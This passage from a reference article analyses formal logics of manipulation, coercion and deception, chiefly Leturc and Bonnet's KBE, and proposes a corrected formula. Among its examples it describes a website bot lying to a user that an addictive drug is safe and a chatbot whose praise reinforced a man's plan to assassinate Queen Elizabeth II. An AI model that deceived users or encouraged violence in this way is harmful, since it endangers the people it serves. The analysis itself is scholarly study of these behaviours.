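The second axiom works in only one direction. If you deliberately bring about φ and ψ together, it doesn't follow that you deliberately bring about φ. Leturc and Bonnet give the example of someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake without deliberately eating the dough and deliberately eating the hazelnuts as separate acts. This isn't very convincing, since most people who choose a hazelnut cake do mean to eat the hazelnuts. Leturc and Bonnet also give a stronger, technical reason. Any statement φ is equivalent to "φ and ⊤", so if deliberately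 bringing about a conjunction always meant deliberately bringing about each part, anyone who deliberately brought about φ would also deliberately bring about ⊤. The third axiom forbids that, so nobody could ever do anything deliberately.

The last two axioms mean that agents always know what they are and aren't doing deliberately. Leturc and Bonnet assume less about knowledge in general. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, their 2022 article, rejects the common assumption that agents always know what they don't know, because the logic is also supposed to describe human beings. Since manipulation in KBE is a deliberate effect, a manipulator always knows that it is manipulating. A man who makes his sister feel guilty whenever he needs money, but sincerely believes that he is only telling her about his troubles, is not a manipulator in this logic.

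### Building the formula

To build the formula in steps, let φ be "the viewer buys the drink", i the company advertising the drink, and j the viewer.

1. **Eⱼφ.** The viewer's actions lead to her buying the drink.
2. **EᵈᵢEⱼφ.** The company deliberately brings this about. This is the formal counterpart of instrumentalisation.
3. **¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ.** The viewer doesn't know that the company deliberately brings this about.
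4. **Eᵈᵢ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ.** The company deliberately brings about her ignorance. This is concealment.

According to Leturc and Bonnet, an ordinary advertiser meets the second condition but not the fourth, and a company that uses subliminal images meets both. But the formula doesn't represent the method, so it has the same problem as the verbal definition when a viewer realises what the company has done but not how. She knows EᵈᵢEⱼφ, so the third condition fails.

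The formula for what Leturc and Bonnet call a soft constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment puts the two parts together under one operator:

**Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ ψ), for some ψ in Σ.**

Σ (sigma) is a finite set of statements that the agents can reason about. It contains φ and ⊤, along with the parts of every statement in it and their negations. The extra statement ψ (psi) is needed because an agent can deliberately bring about a combination of results without deliberately bringing about each part of it. Suppose the company plans to get the viewer to buy the drink without knowing why and also to outsell a rival. It deliberately brings about all of this together, but it doesn't follow that the purchase and the viewer's ignorance of the reason, taken by themselves, count as deliberate. Including ψ lets the formula cover the larger plan. If there is nothing to add, ψ can be ⊤.

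Because Σ is finite, an analyst can miss a manipulation. Leturc and Bonnet point out that even if the formula is false for every ψ in Σ, the agent may have a plan involving statements that aren't in Σ. So an analyst can use the formula to show that someone is manipulating in a given model, but can rule out manipulation only if no agent considers anything outside Σ.

KBE also idealises the target by assuming that agents know everything that logically follows from what they know. Suppose a customer knows that the "independent" reviewer is the seller's brother, as well as several other facts that together prove that the seller arranged the review to get her to buy. KBE counts her as knowing this even if she has never put the facts together, but manipulators often rely on people not doing so. Leturc and Bonnet considered treating concealment as a lack of awareness instead of a lack of knowledge,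 and left that for later work.

### The eight forms

Leturc and Bonnet get eight forms of manipulation from three choices.

A manipulation is **constructive** if the manipulator gets the target to do something, and **destructive** if it keeps the target from doing something. It is **soft** if the formula mentions only what the target's actions lead to (Eⱼ), and **strong** if it mentions what the target does deliberately (Eᵈⱼ). Concealment is **epistemic** if the manipulator makes sure the target doesn't know about the instrumentalisation, and **doxastic** if it makes sure the target doesn't believe the instrumentalisation is happening.

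The first two choices give four possible statements about what the target does. Each of the eight forms is either Eᵈᵢ(X ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢX ∧ ψ) or Eᵈᵢ(X ∧ ¬BⱼEᵈᵢX ∧ ψ), where X is one of these four statements.

| Form | X | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft constructive | Eⱼφ | Viewers buy a drink because of a subliminal image. |
| Strong constructive | Eᵈⱼφ | Voters deliberately choose an option without knowing that someone has steered them to it. |
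| Soft destructive | ¬Eⱼφ | An attacker secretly cuts a computer off from its network. |
| Strong destructive | ¬Eᵈⱼφ | Someone swaps the labels on two voting buttons, so a member can't deliberately vote yes. |

The last example isn't from the paper, but it shows that the word "strong" is misleading for destructive manipulation. The member whose buttons have the wrong labels may still vote yes by accident, so the manipulator has only kept her from doing so deliberately. Cutting the power to both buttons would keep her from voting yes at all. For constructive manipulation, the strong form requires more of the target than the soft one, because whatever someone does deliberately is also something their actions lead to. For destructive manipulation, the strong form requires less, because keeping someone from doing something at all also keeps them from doing it deliberately.

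Epistemic and doxastic concealment differ when the target has a correct belief that falls short of knowledge. Suppose a customer is convinced, correctly, that the seller is playing on her vanity, but only because she thinks all sellers do this. The seller may still be concealing his influence in the epistemic sense, because she doesn't know about it, but not in the doxastic sense, because she believes it. Leturc and Bonnet's general definition counts an act as manipulation if it fits any of the eight forms, so a target may firmly and correctly believe that someone is manipulating her and still count as a victim, as long as she doesn't know it.

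Their example of destructive manipulation is the eclipse attack. In a peer-to-peer network, computers (nodes) exchange messages directly. An attacker isolates one node by blocking its messages in both directions, and makes sure the node doesn't believe it is under attack. If φ stands for any communication with the rest of the network, the attacker deliberately brings about ¬Eⱼφ ∧ ¬BⱼEᵈᵢ¬Eⱼφ. This is a soft destructive manipulation with doxastic concealment, though they say an epistemic version is also possible.

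The eclipse attack also shows how broad the formula is. The attacker doesn't have to affect any of the node's decisions. The node may send exactly the messages it would have sent anyway, but they don't arrive. The formula also counts a burglar as a manipulator if he cuts a phone line so that the owner can't call the police and makes sure the owner doesn't find out. Many people would call this sabotage, but the formula includes it because Eᵈᵢ¬Eⱼφ requires only that i deliberately keeps j's actions from leading to φ, which i may do without influencing what j decides.

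### The seller in four worlds

Leturc and Bonnet's worked example is a seller who builds trust by telling the customer that she is free to check his claims. They note that phrases such as "you are free to" can strongly influence what people choose. Their model represents only what the seller deliberately brings about and what the customer knows, not the phrase he uses.

Let p be "the customer trusts the seller on quality" and q be "the customer buys the product". There are four worlds.

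| World | Trusts him (p) | Buys (q) | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Yes | Yes | The seller builds trust to get her to buy. |
| v | Yes | Yes | The seller doesn't deliberately influence her to buy, but she does. |
| u | No | Yes | She buys and knows that the seller intended to make her buy. |
| a | No | No | She neither trusts him nor buys. |

The seller always knows which world he is in. The customer can't tell w from v, but she can recognise u and a. In worlds w, v and u, her actions lead to her buying the product.

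The seller's list of deliberate effects at w contains seven sets. Four of them are the separate parts of his scheme:

- {w, v}: the customer trusts him.
- {w, v, u}: her actions lead to her buying.
- {w, u, a}: if he deliberately builds her trust, he deliberately gets her to buy.
- {w, v, a}: she doesn't know that he deliberately gets her to buy.

The other three sets, {w}, {w, a} and {w, u}, are on the list because the second axiom requires it to include every combination of these parts. For example, {w, u} contains the worlds that are in both {w, v, u} and {w, u, a}.

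To show that the seller manipulates the customer in w, we need to show that he instrumentalises her and that he conceals it.

1. Eⱼq is true in w, v and u. The set {w, v, u} is on the seller's list at w, so **EᵈᵢEⱼq** is true there. He deliberately gets her to buy.
2. The same set is on his list at u, but not at v or a. So EᵈᵢEⱼq is true in w and u only.
3. When the customer is in w, she can't rule out v, where EᵈᵢEⱼq is false. So she doesn't know that he deliberately gets her to buy. She doesn't know it in v or a either, but in u she does. So ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼq is true in w, v and a.
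4. The set {w, v, a} is on the seller's list at w. So **Eᵈᵢ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼq** is true there. He deliberately keeps her from knowing.
5. By the second axiom, he deliberately brings about both results together. With ⊤ as ψ, this gives **Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼq ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼq ∧ ⊤)**, which is the formula for manipulation.

Leturc and Bonnet use a longer derivation for the first step. At w the seller deliberately builds trust, and he also deliberately ensures that if he builds trust, he gets the customer to buy. Anything he deliberately ensures is true, so he does build trust and the conditional holds, and therefore he gets her to buy. This derivation shows how the scheme works, but we don't need it to evaluate the formula.

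They call this a soft constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment, but all four constructive forms hold at w. The customer deliberately buys the product in w, v and u, so "she deliberately buys" and "her actions lead to her buying" are true in the same worlds. Her beliefs and knowledge also depend on the same worlds in the model, so she doesn't believe anything she doesn't know.

The calculation shows that the formula can be true without contradicting the axioms, but it can't show that real sellers who talk like this are manipulators. The model assumes that the seller at w deliberately keeps the customer from knowing what the seller is doing, by including {w, v, a} in the seller's list. We would need evidence about a real seller to find out whether he does this.

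### Acting through another

Leturc and Bonnet prove a theorem that they connect with an old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means that whoever acts through another person performs the act himself. In the logic, it reads:

**(EᵈᵢEⱼφ ∨ EᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ) ⇒ Eᵢφ**, where ∨ means "or".

If i deliberately gets j to bring about φ, whether or not j does so deliberately, then i's own actions lead to φ. To see why, suppose i deliberately brings it about that j's actions lead to φ. By the first axiom, i's actions lead to j's actions leading to φ. Whatever j's actions lead to is true, so φ is true in every world compatible with what i does, which is what Eᵢφ means. If j brings about φ deliberately, j's actions still lead to φ, so the same argument applies.

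They conclude that someone who manipulates another agent into breaking the law shares responsibility for the crime. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Its conclusion is Eᵢφ, which is also true of the man who staged the car crash and the bystander's death. To infer legal responsibility from that, we need a further principle about when people are responsible for what their actions lead to. The theorem also doesn't depend on concealment, since it applies equally to a friend who openly asks someone to carry a sofa.

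The theorem doesn't establish that i *deliberately* brings about φ, and in KBE this doesn't follow. Suppose you deliberately get your brother to shut the door, so your actions lead to the door being shut. "Your brother's actions lead to the door being shut" and "the door is shut" may be different sets of worlds, since the wind could also have shut it. Your list may contain only the first. KBE then treats the shut door as it treats the bystander's death, even though getting the door shut was probably your whole purpose. Because the operator doesn't extend to consequences, it excludes unwanted side effects, but it can also exclude the purpose of the act.

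### A gap in the formula

The formula for manipulation puts the target's action and their ignorance under a single Eᵈᵢ. But deliberately bringing about both together doesn't imply deliberately bringing about each one, so the formula might be true even if i doesn't deliberately get j to do anything.

The following model shows that this can happen. It is this reference's own check and does not come from Leturc and Bonnet. There are three worlds, w, x and y, and φ is true in w and x. Both agents always know which world they are in and have only true beliefs, and their actions settle which world is actual. So Eⱼφ is also true in w and x. Nothing agent j does is deliberate. Agent i's list contains {w} at world w and {w, x} at world x, and is empty at y.

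| World | Eⱼφ | On i's list | EᵈᵢEⱼφ | KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ | Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | True | {w} | False | False | True |
| x | True | {w, x} | True | True | False |
| y | False | Nothing | False | False | False |

The statement in the last column is true only at w, so its truth set is {w}, which is on i's list at w. So Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ ⊤) is true at w, and i manipulates j according to the formula.

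But j knows everything there is to know at w, so i hides nothing from it. The only reason j doesn't know that i deliberately gets it to act is that this is false. Agent i does deliberately bring about a larger result that includes j's action, but j knows that too. The model also meets all the conditions that KBE places on its models. In particular, no list contains the set of all three worlds, and every set on a world's list contains that world.

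The same thing happens in Leturc and Bonnet's seller example. They describe v as a world where the seller doesn't deliberately influence the customer to buy. His list at v contains {v} and {w, v}. As shown above, {w, v} is also the set of worlds in which she buys without knowing that he deliberately got her to. The formula is therefore true at v too, so it counts him as a manipulator. All he has deliberately done in v is earn her trust, and she trusts him in the same two worlds.

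The extra statement ψ makes the problem worse because it can let side effects count as manipulation again. Consider the café owner who plays slow music only because she likes it. Take a model with one world in which the music plays and the customers stay, one in which there is no music but they stay because of the rain, and one in which there is no music and they leave. In the first world, she deliberately brings about only the music. So it is false in every world that she deliberately gets the customers to stay, and nobody can know that she does. Now let ψ be "the music is playing". The statement "the customers stay, they don't know that she deliberately gets them to stay, and the music is playing" is true only in the first world, which is also the only world where the music plays. Since she deliberately brings about the music, she also counts as deliberately bringing about this statement,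 and the formula classifies her as a manipulator. By the verbal definition she isn't one, because the customers' staying is only a side effect.

In the most extreme case, φ is a tautology, which the definition allows because Σ contains ⊤. Everyone's actions trivially lead to a tautology, so Eⱼ⊤ is always true. Nobody can deliberately bring a tautology about, so nobody can know that i does. The first two parts of the formula are then always true, and the formula reduces to Eᵈᵢψ. Anyone who deliberately brings about anything in Σ therefore counts as manipulating everyone else. Requiring φ to be false in at least one world would rule this case out, but it wouldn't help with the other three.

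A better solution is to require the two parts separately:

**EᵈᵢEⱼφ ∧ Eᵈᵢ¬KⱼEᵈᵢEⱼφ.**

Now i has to deliberately get j to act and also deliberately keep j from knowing it. The first part is false at w in the three-world model, at v in the seller model, for the café owner and for tautologies, so the new formula doesn't count any of them as manipulation. The new formula is still true of the seller at w, because steps 1 and 4 established both parts. Whenever both parts are true, j is ignorant of something that i is doing, so the original formula is also true by the second axiom. The new definition therefore only removes cases. The same change works for the other seven forms.

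It also fits how Leturc and Bonnet list instrumentalisation and concealment before combining them, as separate components, each with its own Eᵈᵢ. If the two are kept separate, the definition may miss a manipulator who deliberately brings about a plan only as a whole, which is the case ψ was meant to cover. But this seems a smaller problem than treating an honest seller as a manipulator, because someone who plans to get another person to act without her knowing it will normally have decided on both parts.

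The verbal definition in *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* also supports the separate version, because it says the manipulator conceals "that effect", which presupposes a deliberate effect. The article keeps the seller example and repeats the calculation of where the customer knows what the seller is doing. Its formula avoids the counterexample if it requires EᵈᵢEⱼφ separately, but has the same gap if it keeps both parts under one Eᵈᵢ with the same axioms. The proofs that KBE is sound and complete show only that the axioms yield exactly the statements that are true in every KBE model, not that the formula matches the definition it was supposed to express.

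## Coercion, persuasion and deception in the same logic

Leturc and Bonnet also use KBE to define coercion, persuasion and deception. The definitions aren't equivalent, so the logic distinguishes all three from manipulation, as they intended. But the formulas for coercion and deception each leave out something most people consider essential.

### The formulas

The symbols are the same as before, with i influencing j.

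| Notion | Formula, for some ψ in Σ | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Eᵈᵢ(Eᵈⱼφ ∧ KⱼEᵈᵢEᵈⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i deliberately gets j to bring about φ deliberately, and makes sure j knows this. |
| Persuasion | Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i deliberately gets j to believe φ. |
| Deception by source concealment | Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵈᵢBⱼφ ∧ ψ) | i deliberately gets j to believe φ, and makes sure j doesn't know that i did this deliberately. |
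| Deception by credible lie | Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Eᵈᵢ(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼBᵢ¬φ ∧ ψ) | i believes φ is false, deliberately gets j to believe it, and makes sure j doesn't know what i really believes. |

In words, Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence by means of pressure, without any dissimulation. Their example is the robber.

Persuasion in KBE is much broader than rational persuasion, because it doesn't matter how i produces the belief. A doctor's explanation, a dealer's lie and a hypnotist's suggestion can all count. But it is narrower than persuasion in the everyday sense, which includes persuading someone to do something, because the formula covers only beliefs.

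Leturc and Bonnet mention half-truths and omissions as forms of deception, but they give formulas only for source concealment and credible lies. Their example of source concealment is traders who spread rumours to get others to buy or sell, without revealing that the rumours are part of a strategy. The car dealer who states a false mileage tells a credible lie.

One of Leturc and Bonnet's theorems helps explain why the formula for a credible lie needs its clause about hiding. If i deliberately gets j to believe φ, then i's actions also lead to j not believing that anyone knows φ to be false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a buyer who thought the dealer knew the mileage was wrong would have to think it was wrong too. Leturc and Bonnet call this concealing contrary beliefs, but it also happens when a doctor tells a patient the truth. The theorem still allows the buyer to trust the mileage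 while knowing that the dealer believes it is wrong, because she thinks he has confused two cars, and the clause about hiding rules this out.

### How the notions overlap

Coercion and strong constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment can't both hold for the same φ. Whatever an agent deliberately brings about is true, so if i coerces j, then j knows that i deliberately got j to act deliberately. Strong manipulation with epistemic concealment requires that j not know this. Coercion is also incompatible with doxastic concealment, because agents in KBE believe whatever they know.

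Someone can coerce and manipulate the same person at the same time. A robber might force a cashier to open the safe and also ask her to fetch a bag from across the room, hiding that he wants to keep her away from the alarm. He coerces her into opening the safe and manipulates her into walking across the room.

The proof doesn't cover soft manipulation, because the operator for deliberate effects doesn't extend to consequences. A customer could therefore know that the seller is deliberately getting her to buy deliberately, without knowing that he is deliberately making her actions lead to a purchase. A real customer in this position is hard to imagine, so the overlap looks like an artifact of the semantics.

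Deception is supposed to be a kind of persuasion. According to Leturc and Bonnet, persuasion becomes deception when ψ represents some form of dissimulation. If we treat everything after Bⱼφ in the source-concealment formula as a single statement, we get the formula for persuasion, but only if Σ contains that statement or an equivalent one. This condition is unnecessary if we require the belief and the concealment separately, as in the corrected formula for manipulation, because EᵈᵢBⱼφ is then one of the requirements for deception.

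Source concealment is also very close to manipulation. If you replace Eⱼφ with Bⱼφ throughout the formula for soft manipulation with epistemic concealment, you get the formula for source concealment. So hidden influence counts as manipulation when it gets someone to do something, and as deception when it gets her to believe something. If a trader secretly starts a rumour that a company is failing, and people believe it and sell their shares, the trader has both deceived and manipulated them.

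### The seller model again

In the seller example, the customer trusts the seller (p) in worlds w and v, which she can't tell apart, and buys (q) in w, v and u. The seller deliberately gets her to buy in w and u, but she knows this only in u.

Leturc and Bonnet conclude that the seller coerces the customer at u. The calculations about belief below are this reference's own, and readers can check them using the seller's lists of deliberate effects. His lists at w and v were given earlier. At u his list contains {u} and {w, v, u}, and at a it contains only {w, a}.

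In u, the seller coerces the customer. She deliberately buys in w, v and u. The set {w, v, u} is on the seller's list at w and u, so in both worlds he deliberately gets her to buy deliberately. She knows this in u, but not in w, where she can't rule out v. The set of worlds where she knows it is {u}, which is on his list at u. So in u he deliberately gets her to buy deliberately and deliberately makes sure she knows it, which meets the formula for coercion.

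**Her belief that she trusts him.** She believes p in w and v. The set {w, v} is on the seller's list in both worlds, so he deliberately gets her to believe p in both. She therefore knows that he has deliberately produced this belief, even though she can't tell the two worlds apart, and there is no source concealment about it in w or any other world. The same reasoning applies to the trust itself, since p is true in the same two worlds.

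She believes q, that she buys, in w, v and u. The seller deliberately produces this belief in w and u, where {w, v, u} is on his list, but u is the only world in which she knows that he does so. She doesn't know it in w, v or a, and {w, v, a} is on his list at w. In w he therefore deliberately produces the belief and deliberately hides that he has done so, which is source concealment.

| World | Coerces her into buying | Persuades her that she trusts him | Persuades her that she buys | Conceals the source of her belief that she buys |
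|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| v | No | Yes | No | No |
| u | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| a | No | No | No | No |

In the table, each part of a formula must hold separately. If everything were under a single Eᵈᵢ, as in the original formulas, the last two columns would also be "Yes" for v, for the same reason that the original manipulation formula is true there.

### Coercion without a threat

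The customer in u doesn't trust the seller and knows that he wants to make her buy, but she buys anyway. Nobody threatens her, and the model includes no harm to her if she walks away.

The formula doesn't distinguish the seller in u from the robber because it leaves out the pressure that Leturc and Bonnet mention in words. Only the robber makes a wrongful threat, which coercion requires under the predominant view among legal scholars, according to Galoob and Sheley (2022) in *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*.

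The formula gives even less plausible results in other cases. A friend who openly asks someone for help with moving house deliberately gets her to help and makes sure she knows it, so by the formula the friend coerces her. A doctor who says "I want to convince you to take this drug", and succeeds, also counts as coercing her patient.

The formula also conflicts with Leturc and Bonnet's remark that ordinary advertising is merely influence, because the advertiser doesn't hide the attempt to sell. A viewer who buys the drink knowing that the advertiser deliberately got her to buy it is in much the same position as the customer in u. The two verdicts are compatible only if we distinguish between not hiding an influence and making sure the target knows about it. An advertiser who doesn't care what viewers realise isn't coercing them. But if the advertisement ends with "We made this film to get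 you to buy our drink", and the company includes the line so that viewers will know what it is doing, the formula may well be true. That would be a strange result, because the company would have turned influence into coercion by being more honest.

The formula for coercion can also miss real coercion. Suppose a man sends his neighbour an anonymous letter threatening to reveal a secret, and she pays him. She knows that somebody is forcing her to pay, but he has made sure she doesn't know it is him. If i is the man, the formula for coercion is false and the formula for manipulation is true.

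The change of wording in *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* doesn't help here, since it concerns what a manipulator conceals. The article also repeats the calculation behind the result in u. Leturc and Bonnet say in the summary that they show coercion, persuasion and deception are different from manipulation. But the seller's behaviour in u can differ from manipulation without being coercion. Any definition that requires only that the influence be deliberate and deliberately made known will give the same result.

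The missing pressure would be hard to add within KBE. One could require ψ to mean "i has threatened j", but this would only label the threat. A threat concerns what will happen to someone if she refuses, and KBE has no operators for the future or for what is good or bad for an agent.

### Deception without a false belief

In w, the seller conceals the source of the customer's belief that she is buying the product. Under Leturc and Bonnet's formula, he deceives her, even though that belief is true. Nobody in the model believes anything false, because Leturc and Bonnet assume for this model that both agents believe exactly what they know.

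This is partly a result of how simple the model is. A customer who buys also knows that she is buying, so getting her to buy is the same as getting her to believe that she is buying. But the problem also arises in more ordinary examples. Suppose a father leaves a book about volcanoes on the kitchen table for his daughter to read, and makes sure she doesn't realise he planned it. She learns that Iceland has volcanoes. The formula counts this as deception, but he hasn't deceived her about Iceland, since her new belief is true and he shares it, though he may have hidden something from her.

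But under the formula there is no deception about trust, where we might most expect it. The customer knows that the seller deliberately won her trust. In w she doesn't know that he also deliberately gets her to buy, and KBE classifies hiding that as manipulation.

A credible lie doesn't require the listener's belief to be false either, only that the liar thinks the statement is false. Suppose the car dealer believes that a previous owner turned back the odometer, but the reading is correct. He assures the buyer that the mileage is genuine, and she believes him. Most people would say that he lied and tried to deceive her but that she ended up with the truth, whereas the formula counts this as successful deception.

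Requiring φ to be false would bring both formulas closer to ordinary deception. They could still cover the seller who palters by truthfully saying that the car drives smoothly, because φ can stand for the false conclusion he wants the buyer to draw, that the car has been reliable. KBE represents what he gets her to believe, whatever words he uses.

### Lies, bluffs and silence

Leturc and Bonnet consider it an advantage that they don't need an operator for communication. But without one, they can't distinguish telling a lie from planting a false belief in some other way. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, do include one. Their logic has operators for belief (B), intention (I) and communication (C). Using i for the speaker and j for the hearer, they define a lie as:

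**Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ**

A speaker lies by communicating σ (sigma, here a single statement) while believing it is false and intending the hearer to believe it. It doesn't matter whether σ is true or how the hearer reacts. The dealer therefore still lies if the buyer dismisses the statement, whereas in KBE this would no longer be a credible lie.

Sakama and colleagues also consider liars who don't expect to be believed. In an example they borrow, a crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, who doesn't suspect that the boss knows. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent won't believe this, but the boss wants him to think that *the boss* believes it. Sakama and colleagues give this case a separate formula, replacing IᵢBⱼσ with IᵢBⱼBᵢσ. KBE can handle it without a new formula by taking φ to be "the boss believes that there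 are no informants", since the boss knows that φ is false and gets the agent to believe it.

Another definition covers a lie told to bring about a different belief. Suppose a salesperson wants a customer to conclude that she will buy a product. He doesn't think she has concluded this yet, but believes she would if she thought the quality was high, so he tells her it is high although he thinks it is low. The liar needn't intend the hearer to believe the lie itself. Someone who lies to a telephone salesman about having something on the stove may only want him to realise that she isn't going to talk.

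Many dishonest speakers neither believe nor disbelieve what they say. Sakama and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling this bullshit, and define it as communicating σ while believing neither σ nor ¬σ. They note that Hans van Ditmarsch defines bluffing similarly, although Frankfurt distinguishes bluffing from bullshit. In their example, a financial consultant paid by the hour recommends buying shares without any idea whether this is a good plan. He doesn't much care what his client believes about shares, as long as she thinks the advice is expert. Sakama and colleagues call it intentional bullshit when the speaker wants the listener to believe what he says, as when a salesperson on commission praises a product he knows nothing about.

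This category fits one version of the trust-building seller, who says "you will not find a better product" with no idea whether it is true. He isn't telling a credible lie, because he doesn't believe the opposite. If he doesn't try to hide that he is trying to convince the customer, he isn't concealing the source either. Under the KBE formulas, he therefore merely persuades her, just as an honest doctor would. KBE's operators can describe his lack of belief, but Leturc and Bonnet don't use them to define a separate kind of deception.

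Sakama and colleagues prove that a speaker who communicates a statement and intends the hearer to believe it is either sincere, lying or intentionally bullshitting, and never more than one of these. They do this by considering each possible state of the speaker's belief.

A person can also be dishonest by saying nothing. They define withholding information as failing to communicate something you believe while intending the other person not to believe it. A job applicant who doesn't mention his criminal record is withholding information if he intends the employer not to find out. They distinguish this from concealing information, which requires doing something to prevent the other person from discovering it, but they give a formula only for withholding. Neither is always wrong, since you may refuse to tell a burglar where your valuables are.

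The distinction matters for the phrase "making sure to conceal" in Leturc and Bonnet's definition of manipulation. Suppose the café owner plays slow music to keep her customers longer and never mentions the reason. She withholds the reason if she keeps quiet so that they won't find out, and conceals it if she tells a customer who asks that the sound system is stuck on one album. KBE describes only results, so it represents both as deliberately bringing about the customers' ignorance.

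### From beliefs to choices

KBE has no principle connecting what people believe with what they do. The seller's trust-building leads to a purchase in w only because the modeler put the purchase there. Bonnet, Leturc and two other logicians supplied this connection in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (2021). Their agents choose among named actions based on what they believe will happen, and each possible course of events is good, bad or neutral for each agent. An optimistic agent picks an action whose best outcome, according to its beliefs, is at least as good as that of any alternative. A pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes instead.

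In the main example, John has back pain and a bot on a website recommends a drug. It tells him that the drug removes all pain and causes no dependency, although it knows the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife Ann learns that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so he stops taking them.

The bot and Ann both influence what John does. The bot changes his beliefs, which Bonnet and colleagues call persuasion, and Ann changes his options, which they call regimentation. They prove that i influences j to take an action if i persuades j that it is the only action that would be good for j, and i knows that j will be able to take it and will choose as an optimist. This holds whether or not what i says is true.

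A burglar who secretly cuts a phone line counts as a manipulator under KBE. Distinguishing beliefs from options would help with this case, because we could then say that he removed an option without persuading anyone.

Bonnet and colleagues define deception as persuading someone of φ while believing that φ will be false. Nothing needs to be hidden, so the father with the volcano book no longer counts as a deceiver. They can also classify deception by its expected effect on the target. The bot's deception is malevolent because the bot believes that accepting its claim will be bad for John. The daughter who invents a stiff dog to get her father to exercise is a benevolent deceiver because she believes that the false belief will do him good. A reckless deceiver doesn't know whether the effect will be good or bad. KBE can't make these distinctions because it has no operator for what is good or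 bad for an agent.

Their definition of smooth-talking is less successful. It requires only that the persuader doesn't *know* φ to be true or false, although they mean it to cover a persuader who is completely uncertain about φ, and describe it as formally equivalent to bullshit. A doctor who sincerely believes that a drug will work, but hasn't ruled out that it might fail, meets the definition if she persuades her patient that it will work. She isn't bullshitting, because she believes what she says. Smooth-talking also requires that the target be convinced, which bullshitting does not.

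| Notion | What the influencer believes about the statement | Must the target come to believe it? | What must the influencer hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source concealment (Leturc and Bonnet) | Anything | Yes | That it deliberately produced the belief |
| Credible lie (Leturc and Bonnet) | That it is false | Yes | Its own disbelief |
| Deception (Bonnet and colleagues) | That it will be false | Yes | Nothing |
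| Smooth-talking (Bonnet and colleagues) | Anything short of knowledge either way | Yes | Nothing |
| Lie (Sakama and colleagues) | That it is false | No | Nothing |
| Bullshit (Sakama and colleagues) | Neither that it is true nor that it is false | No | Nothing |

None of the six definitions requires the statement to be false. Bonnet and colleagues' definition is the closest to ordinary deception, but it still allows the deceiver to be wrong about the facts.

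Their logic loses the distinction KBE was designed to provide between effects an agent aims at and effects it only foresees. To influence j, an agent must know that its choice will have the relevant effect, and the effect must not be inevitable. This excludes unforeseen side effects, but not foreseen ones. If the man who stages a car crash for the insurance knows that it will kill a bystander, then under their logic he brings about the death in the same sense as the crash. The framework also describes only what the target does if it chooses as an optimist or a pessimist, so it is little help with a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without changing what they expect from it.

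### Beliefs that shift gradually

KBE treats belief as all or nothing and does not represent time. People who manipulate others in conversation often work gradually, by encouraging a doubt or answering an objection. Brännström and colleagues model this gradual process as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Every argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and a person comes to believe a claim when its strength for them rises above a threshold. Beliefs change from one turn to the next according to simple rules. If you believe an argument for a claim and see nothing against it, you will believe the claim. If you believe an argument against it and see nothing in its favour, you will stop believing it. Otherwise your beliefs stay as they are.

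One strategy for a manipulator under these rules is to introduce an argument against a claim while keeping the target from learning of one in its favour. The manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. Brännström and colleagues call a statement truthful if the speaker believes it, a lie if the speaker disbelieves it, and a bluff if the speaker does neither. A sequence of truthful statements can still meet their definition of manipulation.

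One real case modelled in the framework is that of a man who was sentenced to nine years in prison over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot that he thought killing her was his purpose. It replied that this was very wise, and when he asked why, it said it knew that he was very well trained. In the model, the strength of his belief in his purpose starts at 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. It rises to 0.8 after the chatbot's praise, falls to 0.4 when he questions that praise, and returns to 0.8 after the answer. KBE could represent him as not believing and then, in a different world, as believing, but it couldn't represent his conviction weakening and recovering while he held the same belief.

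Brännström and colleagues assign beliefs to the man and the chatbot to make the example work, so the numbers don't show what either believed. They assume, for instance, that the man's first statement about his purpose was a lie. Anyone applying the framework to a real transcript would have to infer the beliefs from what the speakers said.

Their conditions for manipulation are also too easy to meet. An agent that expects the target to believe something counts as intending this. An argument counts as concealed if it affects a claim through at least one intermediate step and the target sees no direct link between the two. In the example, "you are very well trained" supports the chatbot's praise only by answering the man's question about it. A doctor who truthfully answers a patient's worry about side effects does the same thing. Her answer weakens an objection to the drug, and the patient,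 who was unconvinced before, now believes that she should take it. If the doctor expected this, and the patient doesn't also see the answer as a direct argument for the drug, all three conditions hold and the doctor's answer counts as manipulation.

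## Manipulation as trickery or interference with reasons

A doctor who truthfully answers a patient's worry about side effects leaves the patient better able to decide, while a swindler leaves his victim less able to. Brännström and colleagues' conditions can count both as manipulators because they don't depend on whether the influence makes the target think better or worse. Many philosophers believe this is what matters. On the trickery account, manipulation leads the target into a faulty belief, desire, emotion or reason. On the reasons account, the manipulator interferes with the target's response to her reasons, or doesn't care how she responds to them. The accounts overlap, because someone with a false belief or misplaced guilt will usually respond badly to her reasons.

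### The levers of belief, desire and emotion

The best-known trickery account comes from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compares a manipulator to someone who operates a machine by adjusting its levers. A person's three main levers are her beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has norms, or ideal settings. To act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further from it.

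| Lever | Norm | How a manipulator violates it |
|---|---|---|
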